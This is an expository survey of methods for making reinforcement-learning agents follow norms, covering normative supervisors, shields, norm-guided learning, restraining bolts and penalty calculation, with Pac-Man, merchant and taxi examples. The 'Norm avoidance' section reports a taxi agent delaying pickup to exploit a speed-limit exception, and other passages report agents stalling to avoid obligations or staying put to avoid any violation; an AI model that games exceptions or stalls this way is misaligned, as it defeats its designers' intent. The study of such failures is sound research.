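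Logical consistency is too narrow a test for a set of norms. The 2013 survey by Alechina and colleagues gives the example of one norm that forbids crossing a red light and another that forbids it but lets the driver make amends by paying a fine. Both norms forbid the same act, but they may differ on whether a driver who has paid the fine counts as compliant. A legislator may also want to check for gaps, such as a speed limit that does not cover motorcycles.

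New norms can come from records of what went wrong. *The Complexity of Data-Driven Norm Synthesis and Revision* (2021) starts with runs already sorted into good and bad, and looks for a conditional norm that every good run obeys and every bad run violates. Alcaraz reports that finding one such norm is NP-complete, as is finding a set of them or the smallest revision of an existing norm. The records may also fit several norms. If the hospital robot woke patients on two nights when the lights were off, the data support either a ban on entering at night or a ban on entering in the dark, but only the first forbids entering on a night when the lights are on.

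IRON, another method Alcaraz describes, creates norms while the system is running. It tries to avoid conflicts and unnecessary restrictions, and generalises its norms to keep the set small. Designers using InstAL, the language for modelling institutions, can instead supply use cases with the desired outcomes, and a learning program revises the rules to produce those outcomes.

### Adjusting sanctions and removing norms

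*Reasoning about Norms Revision* (2018) proposes a supervisor that monitors a running system, checks whether agents obey the norms and whether the system achieves its objectives, and decides which norms to revise. The combination of the two checks suggests what to change:

| | Objective achieved | Objective missed |
|---|---|---|
| Agents mostly comply | Keep the norm | Change what the norm requires |
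| Agents often violate | Consider relaxing the norm | Raise the sanction or improve monitoring |

These are only starting points, because a system may achieve or miss its objective for reasons unrelated to the norm.

A supervisor that adjusts sanctions automatically must also account for violations it does not detect. Suppose 300 of 1,000 passengers travel without a ticket, and inspectors check a random 10% of all passengers and catch about 30 fare dodgers. If the company halves the inspections and the number of fare dodgers rises to 500, the inspectors catch about 25. A supervisor that relied on the number caught would conclude that compliance had improved and might lower the fine. Dividing the number caught by the inspection rate gives the correct estimates of 300 and 500.

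Removing a norm can be harder than adding one, because other norms may depend on it. If the hospital wrote the night ban and the warning duty as a single rule, deleting that rule removes both. But if the warning duty is a separate rule for robots in the ward at night, it remains after the ban is deleted, and a robot must still sound a warning even though it is now allowed to be there.

The designer may also want to remove an obligation that no single norm states. In the earlier fire alarm example, the duty to unlock the drawers when the alarm sounds follows from two norms together, one about returning to the dock and one about unlocking. The hospital can remove this duty by deleting either norm, and the logic does not determine which. Deleting the first means that the robot no longer has to return during a fire, while deleting the second affects every other return to the dock.

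Past violations also complicate the repeal of a norm. The 2018 survey describes a norm under which a person in a railway station is in violation until they buy a subscription. If the railway repeals the norm, it must decide whether people already in violation still have to buy one. If the agent is a reinforcement learner, the norm may also have shaped its learned policy, which contains no separate rule to delete.

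### Norms that emerge from interaction

Norms can also arise without a designer. Shoham and Tennenholtz ended their paper by asking whether agents could converge on a social law by trial and error, and many researchers have since simulated this. Morris-Martin and colleagues use "norm" for behaviour that is common in a society, and in most of the simulations they review, a norm counts as having emerged once a large share of the agents choose the same action. This is a weaker notion than a rule about what agents ought to do, because most robots may pass one another on the right only because it is convenient.

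The simulations usually assume that agents are selfish and receive a numerical payoff after each interaction. An agent repeats the actions that give it the highest payoffs and need not recognise that it is following a norm. This assumption largely determines the results, since the action that spreads is usually the one with the highest payoff. Sen and Airiau tested cases in which several combinations of actions had equal payoffs, and found that each became the norm equally often. Agents also took longer to converge when they had more actions to choose from. Hu and Leung ran a similar study in which small groups settled on different actions and no norm spread to the whole population.

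Other simulations add punishment. Enough agents must be willing to punish violations to change how the rest behave, but one paper suggests that adding more enforcers beyond some point is not worthwhile.

An emergent norm needs no central author and can adapt when circumstances change, whereas a designer who fixed the norms in advance may have to reprogram every agent. But a designer can check a proposed norm against the system's purpose before anyone follows it. The outcome of emergence depends on the payoffs and may be bad for many of the agents. As an example, Morris-Martin and colleagues cite a study of extortion rackets, which are a norm in places the Mafia controls.

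They suggest combining the two approaches in a system that detects when a behaviour has become common and records it as an explicit norm. The system would still need a way to reject norms that support extortion. It could test each candidate norm against stated objectives, as a designer would, but this would work only if extortion violated those objectives.

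## Norm reasoners that supervise learning agents

Like the simulated agents in studies of emergent norms, a reinforcement learner has no explicit rules to follow. An engineer can supply them by connecting the learner to a separate program that reasons about norms. Neufeld, Bartocci and colleagues introduced one such program, which they call a normative supervisor, in 2021 and describe it in *Enforcing ethical goals over reinforcement-learning policies* (2022). It uses defeasible deontic logic to work out which of the agent's available actions comply with the norms, and the agent chooses among those.

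### One move in a game of Pac-Man

Their test case is the arcade game Pac-Man, in which the player moves through a maze, eating food pellets and avoiding two ghosts. When Pac-Man eats a power pellet, the ghosts become scared, and he can eat them for 200 points each. The researchers added one norm, that Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.

The agent had already learned to play through Q-learning. For each state s and action a, this method estimates Q(s, a), the total reward the agent can expect if it takes a in s and plays well afterwards. Without a supervisor, the agent takes the action with the highest Q(s, a) in the current state.

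Suppose Pac-Man is in column 2, row 3 of the maze, and a scared ghost is two cells to the north, in row 5. With the supervisor attached, the agent chooses its move as follows:

1. The labels of the current state become facts: the two positions, and the fact that the ghost is scared.
2. Constitutive norms add further facts. A ghost next to the cell that Pac-Man would enter by moving north counts as being in range of that move.
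3. The norms become defeasible rules. The ban is ⇒ O ¬Eat, and another rule applies it to the move: Scared, InNorthRange, O ¬Eat ⇒ O ¬North.
4. The theorem prover SPINdle derives O ¬North, and the supervisor removes that move from the list.
5. The agent takes the remaining move with the highest Q-value.

The ghost might step out of the way, but the supervisor rules out any move that could end with Pac-Man eating it.

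Sometimes no move complies with the norms, for example when Pac-Man is trapped between two scared ghosts. The supervisor then looks for the least bad action. For each action, it assumes the action is obligatory, runs the prover again, and computes a score by subtracting the number of rules defeated from the number applied. The agent chooses among the actions with the highest score. Because the score depends on the number of rules, a ban written as two rules counts twice as much as the same ban written as one.

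In 1,000 games without the supervisor, the agent ate an average of 1.74 ghosts per game and won 90.9% of games. With the supervisor, it ate 0.043 ghosts per game and won 90.7%. Its average score fell from 1,608 to 1,210, mostly because it earned fewer points for eating ghosts. The remaining violations occurred in states where no action complied with the norms. Since the norms are separate from the learned policy, a designer can change them without retraining the agent, and the supervisor can log the facts and rules behind each violation.

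### Shielding

Shielding also blocks actions, but the designer specifies safe behaviour as a formula in temporal logic. *Learning Normative Behaviour Through Automated Theorem Proving* (Neufeld 2024) explains that a program combines this formula with a simplified model of the environment before the agent starts. The resulting shield blocks any action that could lead to an unsafe state, or that carries too high a risk of doing so.

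A shield can therefore look further ahead than the supervisor, which checks only the next action. Neufeld gives the example of a self-driving car whose planned route crosses a private road that it may not enter. The supervisor stops the car at the entrance, and the car has to turn back. If the road leading there is one-way, the car must either trespass or reverse illegally. A shield with an accurate map could have kept the car off the one-way road, but somebody has to supply that map, whereas the supervisor needs only the labels of the current state.

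Shields are less useful after a violation, because a formula that only bans the hospital robot from the ward at night does not specify what the robot should do if it enters. Neufeld and colleagues chose defeasible deontic logic partly because it can derive the duty to warn from the violation. Their supervisor also runs the prover during operation, so it can apply a new rule immediately, whereas a designer would have to compute a new shield.

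### Norm-guided learning

A supervised agent may play badly because it learned to play without the norms. In a 2022 paper, Neufeld therefore used the same prover during training, a method called norm-guided learning. The agent receives its ordinary reward and a separate penalty:

R_N(s, a) = −1 if the prover derives that action a is forbidden in state s, and 0 otherwise

The agent learns one set of Q-values for compliance and another for the game. To choose an action, it keeps the actions with the highest compliance value and, of these, takes the one with the highest game value.

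Neufeld tested the method on a five-by-three board with one ghost. Each agent trained for 9,000 games and then played 1,000.

| Training | Supervisor active during play | Games won | Average score | Ghosts eaten per game |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | No | 68.5% | 442 | 0.851 |
| Ordinary | Yes | 46.6% | 25 | 0 |
| Norm-guided | No | 82.0% | 434 | 0.142 |
| Norm-guided | Yes | 86.3% | 448 | 0.001 |

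The supervisor alone eliminated violations but made the agent play badly, because the agent's Q-values still reflected a game in which it could eat the ghost. Norm-guided learning alone left about a sixth of the violations. The agent won the most games when the two methods were combined, which also almost eliminated violations.

Neufeld also proved that the size of the penalty does not matter if the agent never trades compliance for points. Changing the penalty from −1 to −10 multiplies every compliance value by ten, which leaves their order unchanged. Designers of such an agent therefore don't have to find a suitable penalty by experiment. Neufeld also tested an agent that adds its compliance value and its points value, and for that agent the designer must choose a large enough weight for compliance.

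Giving compliance absolute priority can also stop an agent from doing its job. In a larger maze, where agents had to estimate their Q-values from a few features of the state, the agent that put compliance first stayed at its starting position because it could not violate any norms there.

### Conflicts and contrary-to-duty obligations

Neufeld acknowledged that norm-guided learning has trouble with two kinds of case, one of which is a conflict between norms that is resolved by giving one priority. For example, a driver may not exceed the speed limit but ought to do so when taking a dying child to hospital. The prover classifies speeding in this case as compliant, so the agent receives no penalty and has no reason to avoid such conflicts. The lack of a penalty is fair if the driver did not cause the conflict, but the method cannot distinguish this from a conflict the agent caused itself, where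 it would not be fair.

The other problem is contrary-to-duty obligations. In Neufeld's 2024 paper, a travelling merchant collects wood and ore and takes them to market. Some areas on the way are dangerous, and bandits attack there. The merchant must not enter a dangerous area, but if it is attacked in one, it must negotiate, which it can do by handing over its goods. Every route to the market passes through at least one dangerous area.

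After norm-guided training, the merchant avoided the second dangerous area but fought the bandits in the first. It was already violating the ban on being there, so every action incurred the same penalty of −1, and fighting let it keep its goods.

Neufeld's solution is to count violations. A violation now occurs whenever the prover can derive that something is obligatory but cannot derive that it is the case. If the merchant fights, it violates two norms, the ban on being in the area and the duty to negotiate. If it hands over its goods, it violates only the ban. The agent now chooses in three stages:

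1. It keeps the actions with the highest long-term value for compliance.
2. Among these, it keeps the actions that violate the fewest norms now.
3. Among these, it takes the action with the highest value for its task.

With this rule, the merchant handed over its goods. In a version with four dangerous areas, the merchant chose to enter the second one because the only way to avoid it led through two others.

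The new definition of a violation also corrects a fault in the supervisor's rules. The earlier version passed bans down from abstract acts to concrete ones, as when the ban on eating ghosts became a ban on moving north. Duties can't be passed down in the same way. If singing also counted as negotiating, passing down the duty to negotiate would oblige the merchant both to sing and to hand over its goods, although it can perform only one action at a time. Under the new definition, either action fulfils the duty.

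However, the count of violations only breaks ties. The long-term value still includes a penalty of −1 for each step with any violation, however many norms the agent breaks in it. Other things being equal, an agent would rather break five norms in one step than one norm in each of two steps. A designer who cares about the total would have to make the penalty depend on the count, but then the size of each penalty would matter again.

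Running a prover at every step of training is also slow. Neufeld instead calculates the number of violations in advance for every action and every combination of labels that the norms mention. For the merchant, this took about half a second and reduced training time by 99.5%. The number of combinations doubles with each additional label, so the method suits norms that mention few labels. The supervisor also could not enforce the hospital's delivery duty, because the logic has no deadlines.

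### Learning from several stakeholders

The supervisor relies on someone having already decided which exceptions apply. Alcaraz's thesis, presented in March 2026, combines norm-guided learning with the Jiminy advisor, which compares the arguments of several stakeholders. The design is called π-NoCCHIO, where π is the usual symbol for a learned policy.

Each stakeholder has a stored model, called an avatar, containing the arguments that the stakeholder considers relevant to each norm. After every action, a component called the judge checks the resulting state. If the agent has not complied with a norm, the judge gathers the avatars' arguments about whether the norm applies. It accepts every argument that no other argument attacks, rejects the arguments that the accepted ones attack, and repeats this with the rest. If the norm is found to apply, the agent receives a penalty of −1.

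For example, suppose an autonomous taxi stops on the road to pick up a customer, and a norm forbids stopping there. The taxi company's avatar argues that taxis are an exception. The avatar for law enforcement replies that there is a parking space nearby. No other argument attacks this reply, so the judge accepts it, rejects the exception and records a violation.

Like Neufeld's agent, the taxi learns separate values for violations and rewards, and considers violations first. In Alcaraz's illustration, stopping at once is worth 100 points and driving to the parking space at 70 km/h is worth 80, but both involve violations. Driving there legally is worth 60 points at 50 km/h and 40 at 30 km/h, so the taxi drives at 50 km/h.

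The taxi does not need the avatars after training, so the operator can remove them, which keeps the stakeholders' reasoning private. Investigators can reconnect them after an accident. Because the judge assesses the outcomes of actions, the agent can also learn that some legal actions tend to lead to violations later.

Alcaraz tested the design on a grid of ten by ten cells. The taxi had to collect a passenger and drive to a building without using the pavement, speeding or stopping on the road. One passenger waited on the road and another at a parking space, which cost the taxi five points. After two million training steps, the results in four versions of the task were as follows:

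- Taxi-A: the agent scored 77 without any violations, against a possible 79. It could not tell exactly when morning ended and wasted a move.
- Taxi-B: waiting without a passenger cost nothing. The agent reached the maximum of 140.5 without any violations.
- Taxi-C: a simulated operator sometimes reinstated the speed limit when an exception would have lifted it. The agent obeyed.
- Taxi-D: a short cut crossed the pavement. The standard agent went the long way round, while a more tolerant version took the short cut and earned more at the cost of one violation.

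The tolerant agent considers any action whose expected number of violations is within a fixed margin of the lowest. This can prevent it from giving up a large reward to avoid a very small risk of violation. But the margin applies separately to each decision, so it does not limit the total number of violations over a journey.

These results show that an agent can learn from the judge's verdicts, but the tests used only three norms and two stakeholders on a small grid. Alcaraz compared the standard and tolerant versions with each other, but not with Neufeld's agent.

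### Norm avoidance

The agent earned a perfect score in Taxi-B, but it did so while exploiting an exception that lifted the speed limit for late taxis. A taxi counted as late if it had a passenger in the evening, so the agent learned to wait until evening before collecting its passenger so that it could drive fast. This violated no norm, but the exception was not meant for taxis that made themselves late on purpose.

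This is an example of norm avoidance. In Alcaraz's definition, it occurs when an exception has suspended a norm, the agent acts against the norm, and the agent has neither of two excuses:

- Something other than the agent suspended the norm, and the agent could not reach its goal while complying with it.
- The agent suspended the norm on a fully compliant path to one of its goals, and no compliant path would have left the norm in force.

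The thesis's definition, taken literally, requires both excuses, but either one is enough in its worked examples. In one example, a car may drive on the pavement only if an obstacle blocks the road. The car may use the pavement if there is no other route, but it should take a longer legal route if there is one.

An agent that avoids norms may still do its job, unlike one that games its reward, but it does so by exploiting an exception to the norms. Alcaraz compares this to people adopting dogs during the COVID-19 lockdowns because dog owners were allowed out for walks.

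To discourage norm avoidance, Alcaraz has agents learn additional values that predict whether an action will suspend a norm and whether the agent will later act against it. An agent counts as responsible for suspending a norm if another available action would have made the suspension less likely. Alcaraz tested three methods on six examples with only a few states each. All three methods put avoiding violations first and reward last.

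| Method | What the agent considers between violations and reward | Correct cases | Designer must identify goals |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward only | Not applicable | 1 of 6 | No |
| Lex | Acting against norms it suspended itself | 4 of 6 | No |
| Lex-C | As Lex, then goals reached, then acting against any norm | 5 of 6 | Yes |
| Lex-O | As Lex-C, but excuses a suspension that served a legitimate goal | 6 of 6 | Yes |

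Lex fails when an obstacle blocks the road and a longer route exists. It ignores norms suspended by something other than the agent, so it takes the pavement instead of the longer route. Both Lex and Lex-C fail in a case where an agent manages a household's energy. The agent may buy from the national grid only if it has taken less than it needs from a shared pool. Alcaraz thinks the agent should be free to buy if it took less to help its neighbours. Lex and Lex-C still treat it as responsible for suspending the restriction, whereas Lex-O lets it buy.

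The hospital robot shows why the list of goals matters. Suppose the robot finds a patient collapsed in the ward's doorway and raises the alarm. The alarm lifts the night ban, and the robot is responsible for lifting it because it could have stayed silent. Under Lex, the robot would then stay outside, as it should if it had raised a false alarm. Lex-O can excuse the robot, but only if the designer has listed reporting emergencies as one of its goals. If the designer failed to foresee this, the robot would be too cautious in a real emergency.

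The score of six out of six is also weak evidence, because Alcaraz designed the examples and the methods, and decided which behaviour was correct. Alcaraz compared the methods with an agent that ignores norms altogether, but an ordinary norm-guided learner would have been a fairer comparison. In all six examples, the outcome of each action is certain. The methods also do not cover agents that cooperate, such as one robot raising the alarm so that another can enter the ward.

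### Repairing a learned policy

A designer may already have an agent that does its job well and want to change its behaviour only where it breaks a norm. In 2025, Adam and Eiter proposed "policy fixes", which change a learned policy's decisions as little as possible to make it comply. The method treats the repair as a planning problem in answer set programming, according to *Scalable Learning of Challenging Normative Behaviours with Deep RL* by Neufeld, Engesser and Tappler. The original version used Q-values stored in a table, and that same year other researchers extended it to agents that use neural networks.

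To plan a repair, the program needs an abstract model of the environment so that it can predict where a changed decision would lead. To reroute the hospital robot, for example, it would need a model that includes the corridors and lifts. If the model leaves out a locked door, the repaired route may comply with every norm but never reach the pharmacy. An ordinary reinforcement learner doesn't need such a model, which is one of its main attractions.

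The method also covers only maintenance obligations, which require a condition to hold continuously until a deadline, as the night ban does. The delivery duty is an achievement obligation, which the robot fulfils by doing something once before a deadline, so a policy fix could not enforce it.

### When the labels are wrong

Every method here that uses a norm reasoner relies on labels to describe the agent's situation. In Pac-Man, the game supplies exact positions. A robot has to infer its position from sensors, and a theorem prover that receives a false fact will draw a valid but useless conclusion from it. Neufeld and colleagues concede in their deep-learning paper that correct labels are a strong assumption in many real problems. They suggest that a separate system, such as one that detects objects in images, could supply the labels. Researchers could then study labelling and norm reasoning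 separately, but the detection system's errors would still affect the norm reasoner. The robot arm described earlier sometimes broke its rules for this reason.

Missing labels are as harmful as false ones. Neufeld's 2024 version of the supervisor treats any label absent from a state as false. If the hospital robot's sensors miss the threshold, the supervisor derives no duty to sound the warning and logs no violation. π-NoCCHIO distinguishes false statements from unknown ones, but an avatar can still argue from missing information. In the taxi example, if nothing shows that the taxi is in service, the company's avatar concludes that it is not.

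The learner's features must also capture the distinctions in the norms. In Neufeld's larger maze, a new permission allowed Pac-Man to eat the blue ghost but not the orange one. The prover could distinguish the ghosts, but the learner's features recorded only how many were nearby, so the norm-guided agent kept avoiding both. When Neufeld gave each ghost its own feature, the agent ate 0.81 blue ghosts per game, though it also ate 20 orange ones over 1,000 games. Neufeld had to choose these features by hand, which may be impractical for a large set of norms.

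Errors are harder to correct if they occur during training. If a supervisor is active while the agent works, an engineer can repair a faulty sensor and the next decision will use the correct label. But if a norm-guided learner trained with the faulty sensor, its Q-values reflect the error, and the engineer must retrain it.

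## Training agents with penalties for violations

Restraining bolts can handle norms with deadlines, which the normative supervisor cannot, and they need no theorem prover during training. They use norms written in temporal logic and convert each formula into a small automaton before training starts. *Foundations for Restraining Bolts* (De Giacomo, Iocchi and colleagues, 2019) took the name from the device that keeps droids obedient in *Star Wars*.

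### From formulas to automata

Linear temporal logic describes infinite runs, but a training episode ends, so restraining bolts use a version of the logic for finite runs. A program can turn any formula of this version into a finite automaton, a machine that reads the labels of one step at a time and enters an accepting state when the run so far satisfies the formula. To detect a violation of the delivery duty, three states are enough:

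- Idle: no urgent order is outstanding. An order moves the automaton to Waiting.
- Waiting: a delivery moves the automaton back to Idle. If thirty minutes pass first, it moves to Late.
- Late: this is the accepting state, because the robot has missed the deadline.

The learner needs the automaton's current state as input. An empty corridor looks the same whether or not an order is outstanding, so a robot that observed only the corridor could not behave differently in the two cases. The bolt therefore adds the automaton's state to the learner's state. With N formulas, the extended state is (q₁, …, q_N, s), where s is the learner's original state and each q is the current state of one automaton. Rewards depend only on the extended state and the latest step, so ordinary reinforcement learning works.

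The original bolt gives the learner an extra reward whenever a formula is true. In one example, a robot serves drinks and snacks at a party. It senses where it is and where the people and items are, and without a bolt it learns only to bring one item to somebody. The bolt requires it to serve each guest exactly one drink and one snack, and no alcohol to minors. The bolt has its own sensors for the guests' identities, their ages and what they have received, but it sends the robot only the automaton's state and the rewards. In a simulation with two guests, the robot learned to comply in about a minute.

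A designer can attach the same bolt to different agents. In the arcade game Breakout, one bolt required the player to clear the columns of bricks from left to right. It worked both for an agent that could only bounce a ball off a paddle and for one that could also shoot.

De Giacomo and colleagues prove that the best behaviour over the extended states is also the best behaviour for the original task and the bolt together. The proof assumes that the learner's own state and the automata's states are together enough to predict what happens next. The party example met this requirement because the guests sat in fixed places. If they had changed seats between episodes, the robot could not have known, before serving a guest, whether that guest was the minor. The theorem doesn't guarantee compliance during or after training, since a bolt may require something the agent cannot do.

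### Why rewarding compliance fails

Many norms are conditional, and an agent complies with a conditional norm whenever the condition is false. AIhub's *#IJCAI2025 distinguished paper* (2025) gives the example of a rule that cars must stop if pedestrians are at a crossing. A car rewarded for satisfying this rule earns the reward at every moment when there are no pedestrians, so it may learn to prolong its journey.

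Sometimes no reward, however large, prevents this. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan show this in *Norm Compliance in Reinforcement Learning Agents via Restraining Bolts*, using the travelling merchant described earlier. Bandits have attacked the merchant, and a rock and a tree lie between it and the market. It earns 50 points for extracting ore or wood and 100 for each item it sells, but a norm forbids extracting wood. It can also stay with the bandits, trying and failing to escape, until the episode ends and it loses 50 points.

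The table gives the value of each plan when the learner discounts rewards by a factor of 0.9 per step. The bolt either adds r for each step without a violation or subtracts p for each violation.

| Plan | Value of the task | Added by rewarding compliance | Deducted by penalising violation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sell ore only | 75.4 | 6.51r | 0 |
| Sell ore and wood | 143.0 | 5.86r | 0.66p |
| Stay with the bandits | −10.3 | 7.94r | 0 |

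The reward r must be greater than 103.14 for selling only ore to beat selling both, but less than 59.99 for it to beat staying with the bandits. No reward satisfies both conditions. A different discount factor might help, but the designer may already have tuned it to the task. With penalties, any penalty p greater than 103.14 makes the legal trip the best plan, and staying with the bandits earns nothing.

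### Violation specifications

Neufeld and colleagues therefore proposed normative restraining bolts, which penalise violations. Anderson had reduced obligation to the avoidance of a violation, and the bolts follow this idea but give each norm its own numerical penalty. The bolt represents each norm as a violation specification, a formula that becomes true when the agent violates the norm. In the formulas below, F again means "now or later", and p U q means that q is true now or later and p is true at every step before then.

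- Immediate obligation (whenever β is true, α must be true): F(β ∧ ¬α). The warning duty becomes F(Night ∧ InWard ∧ ¬Warn).
- Maintenance obligation (once β is true, α must stay true until the deadline δ): F(β ∧ (¬δ U ¬α)). The night ban becomes F(TenPM ∧ (¬SixAM U InWard)).
- Achievement obligation (once β is true, α must become true before δ): F(β ∧ (¬α U δ)). The delivery duty becomes F(Order ∧ (¬Delivered U ThirtyMinutes)).

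Small details of these formulas affect what counts as a violation. Under the last formula, a delivery at the step when the thirty minutes run out is late, but if the episode ends before the deadline, there is no violation.

The learner's reward for taking action a in the extended state is then

R′(q₁, …, q_N, s, a) = R(s, a) − Σ rᵢ

where R is the ordinary reward, rᵢ is the penalty for violating norm i, and the sum covers the norms whose automata reach an accepting state on this step.

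A formula that begins with F stays true once it becomes true, so the automaton would remain in its accepting state for the rest of the episode. The bolt therefore resets the automaton after each violation. For immediate and achievement obligations, the automaton returns to its initial state. For maintenance obligations, it returns to its previous state, because the norm is still in force and the agent can violate it again. Without resets, the merchant would have entered the second dangerous area as well, because after its first violation it would have received the same penalties whether or not it entered.

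Contrary-to-duty obligations need no special treatment, because each norm has its own formula and penalty. Neufeld and colleagues set a penalty of 5 for entering a dangerous area and 120 for failing to hand over the goods when attacked there. The merchant entered the first dangerous area, which it could not avoid, handed over its goods, and stayed out of the second area. The formula for the second norm refers to the action of handing over goods, whereas the original bolt's formulas could refer only to features of the state.

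To allow an exception, the designer adds another formula with a reward that cancels the penalty. In one test, the merchant received a 100-point penalty for extracting wood, but a permission restored those points if it was carrying no wood. The merchant extracted wood once and then stopped. The bolt checks only whether the exception applies, so it does not discourage norm avoidance.

### Calculating the penalties

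Neufeld and colleagues found these penalties by trial and error, which becomes awkward when norms conflict. In 2025 they introduced ordered normative restraining bolts, for which the designer ranks the norms and a program calculates the penalties. Neufeld, Ciabattoni and Tulcan, in *Combining MORL with Restraining Bolts to Learn Normative Behaviour*, treat each norm as a separate objective, as in multi-objective reinforcement learning (MORL). Each possible policy π then has a list of values V(π), containing minus the expected number of violations of each norm, followed by the expected reward from the task. The program works as follows:

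1. It calculates the convex hull, the set of policies that are best for at least one choice of penalties. The algorithm, convex-hull value iteration, works like the standard method for calculating the value of each state, but it stores a whole set of value lists where the standard method stores one number.
2. From this set, it selects the policy π* that best respects the ranking. This policy has the fewest violations of the top norm, then the fewest violations of the second norm among the policies that tie on the first, and so on.
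3. It solves a linear program to find the smallest penalties that make π* better than every other policy in the set.
4. The agent trains by Q-learning with these penalties.

With w = (r₁, …, r_N, 1) for the penalties and the weight of the task, the linear program is:

minimise r₁ + … + r_N
subject to w · V(π*) ≥ w · V(π) + ε for every other π in the set, and rᵢ > 0 for every norm

Here ε is a small positive margin. In general the condition must hold in every state, but if the agent always starts from the same state, checking that state is enough.

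In the main test, the merchant's first priority was to reach the market before sunset and its second was to stay out of dangerous areas. The program set penalties of 15.5 for missing the deadline and 57.5 for entering a dangerous area. With these penalties, the merchant crossed the one dangerous area it could not avoid, stayed out of the other although the route through it offered more resources, and arrived on time. With only the ban on dangerous areas, the merchant circled near its home until the episode ended.

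It may seem odd that the norm with lower priority has the larger penalty. A simplified example without discounting shows how this can happen. Suppose the merchant has three options:

- Stay at home: it earns nothing and misses the deadline.
- Take the safer route: it earns 50 and crosses one dangerous area.
- Take the richer route: it earns 100 and crosses two.

The designer wants the merchant to take the safer route. Crossing the second area earns an extra 50, so the penalty for each area must be more than 50, say 51. The safer route is then worth −1 and the richer one −2. A penalty of 2 for missing the deadline is enough to make staying at home worse than the safer route, because the merchant's earnings already provide most of the incentive to go to market. If the designer instead set the penalty for danger at 60 and left the deadline penalty at 2, the safer route would be worth −10, and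 the merchant would stay at home and violate the more important norm. The size of a penalty therefore reflects how much extra incentive the agent needs, and a designer who sets penalties by the importance of the norms can get the opposite of the intended ranking.

When the merchant had to avoid dangerous areas and hand over its goods if attacked, the program set penalties of 2.9 and 67.7, compared with the 5 and 120 chosen by hand. In a third test, extracting wood was banned, with a penalty of 88.1. After 15 steps, a permission took effect that let the merchant extract wood when it carried none. The merchant passed the first tree, used the permission at the second and then obeyed the ban again. Because the agent learns separate Q-values for each norm, a designer can suspend a norm by setting its weight to zero, although the program may have to solve the linear program again. The theorems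 assume a fixed set of norms, so they do not guarantee that the old Q-values will produce the best behaviour after the set changes.

Neufeld and colleagues prove that if in every state some action is optimal for all the norms, there is a policy that minimises the violations of each norm. They also prove that if the norms conflict, any policy that is optimal under the calculated penalties respects the ranking. Both results concern optimal behaviour, which the agent may not reach in a limited number of training episodes, and neither limits violations during training. Both also discount violations, so later ones count for less. With a discount factor of 0.9, a violation ten steps away counts about a third as much as one now, so an optimal agent would accept two violations then to avoid one now.

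The calculation also took about 2.5 hours on one processor core and up to 256 GB of memory for the two conflicting norms, although the merchant's map is small. The number of policies in the convex hull can grow exponentially with the number of states, and each norm multiplies the number of states by the size of its automaton. Value iteration also uses the environment's transition probabilities, so the designer needs a model of the environment to calculate the penalties, even though the Q-learner doesn't need one.

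### When strict priority fails

Even if the calculation took little compute, a strict ranking can produce useless behaviour, as it did in the Pac-Man agent that never left its starting position. In an example from Neufeld and colleagues, a self-driving car's most important norm is to avoid collisions. The car risks a collision whenever it leaves the garage and has no risk inside, so under a strict ranking it stays parked and ignores its passenger and all its other norms.

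*Normative Narrator* (Neufeld and van Berkel, 2026) describes a less extreme case, in which a norm reasoner supervises a taxi. With the reasoner, the taxi violated its norms less often overall, but the share of passengers it delivered fell from 98% to 55%, partly because it spent so long waiting in safe places during hurricanes.

Neufeld and colleagues replace the strict ranking with a score ζ, which is easiest to read as a sum of two parts:

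ζ = (average reward ÷ maximum reward) + Σ b^w(i) × (share of possible violations of norm i that the agent avoids)

The number w(i) is the rank of norm i. More important norms have higher ranks, and two norms can share a rank. The designer chooses b. A very large b restores the strict ranking, while a smaller b lets a big improvement on a minor norm outweigh a slight loss on a major one.

By choosing b, the designer decides how much harm to tolerate. Suppose the car has one norm of rank 1, a collision is the only possible violation on each trip, and completing the trip earns the maximum reward. With b = 10, a parked car scores 10, while a car that completes its trips but has a collision on 9% of them scores 1 + 9.1 = 10.1. The second car scores higher even though its collision rate would be unacceptable on the road. With b = 1,000, driving scores higher than parking only if the car has a collision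 on fewer than one trip in a thousand.

### Pac-Man with neural networks

In 2026, Neufeld and colleagues combined bolts with two deep-learning methods to use them in larger environments. A deep Q-network (DQN) estimates Q-values with a neural network, so it does not need a table entry for every state. Proximal policy optimization (PPO) adjusts the learned policy directly, in steps of limited size. Both methods received 83 features of the game, such as the ghosts' positions, together with the current state of each automaton. The maze had 55 food pellets, two ghosts and two power pellets.

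The researchers combined four norms in different ways:

- Vegan: Pac-Man must not eat ghosts.
- Blue permission: Pac-Man may eat the blue ghost. With the vegan norm, this makes the "vegetarian" set.
- Hungry: Pac-Man must eat a ghost before its score reaches 100.
- Penalty: after eating a ghost, Pac-Man must stop for one turn.

Calculating the penalties exactly was not feasible, so they searched by sampling. For each set of norms, they tried 100 combinations of penalties between 50 and 5,000, trained five agents with each, and kept the combination with the highest ζ for b = 10. Training one agent for 20 million steps takes about five hours on one core, so a search with runs of that length takes roughly 2,500 core-hours. When they also tried the search on the merchant, the penalties differed from those found by the exact method because the search does not look for the smallest ones, but the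 merchant learned the same behaviour.

Without a bolt, the agents ate about 3.7 ghosts per game and won 84% to 85% of games. The table shows the results with bolts, averaged over 20 agents that each played 10,000 games.

| Norms | Violations per game, DQN | Violations per game, PPO | Games won, DQN | Games won, PPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vegan | 0.009 | 0.005 | 93% | 89% |
| Vegetarian | 0.053 | 0.024 | 90% | 88% |
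| Hungry | 0.121 | 0.056 | 82% | 83% |
| Hungry and vegan | Hungry 0.406; vegan 0.093 | Hungry 0.036; vegan 1.032 | 18% | 82% |
| Hungry, vegan and penalty | Hungry 0.119; vegan 0.860; penalty 0 | Hungry 0.033; vegan 1.099; penalty 0.003 | 77% | 90% |

The vegan agents won more often than the agents without a bolt, but their scores fell from about 1,490 to between 839 and 869, mainly because they gave up the points for eating ghosts. Under the vegetarian norms, PPO had fewer violations than DQN, but it also used the permission to eat blue ghosts much less, eating 0.73 per game against DQN's 1.90. Neufeld and colleagues think PPO had more difficulty using the features to tell the ghosts apart.

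The hungry and vegan norms conflict, and the hungry norm has priority, so Pac-Man does best by eating one ghost early and no more, which PPO learned to do. DQN ate few ghosts, violated the hungry norm in about 40% of games and won only 18%. Judging by the figures, Pac-Man neither ate a ghost nor reached 100 points in about half of DQN's games. Those games ended before the deadline, so neither norm was violated. Penalties remove the reward for stalling, but an agent can still escape an achievement obligation if the episode ends before the deadline.

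The comparison is somewhat unfair to DQN because the researchers used PPO to search for the penalties for this set of norms. DQN did much better when they added the duty to stop, with its own set of penalties, so the penalties may explain part of the failure.

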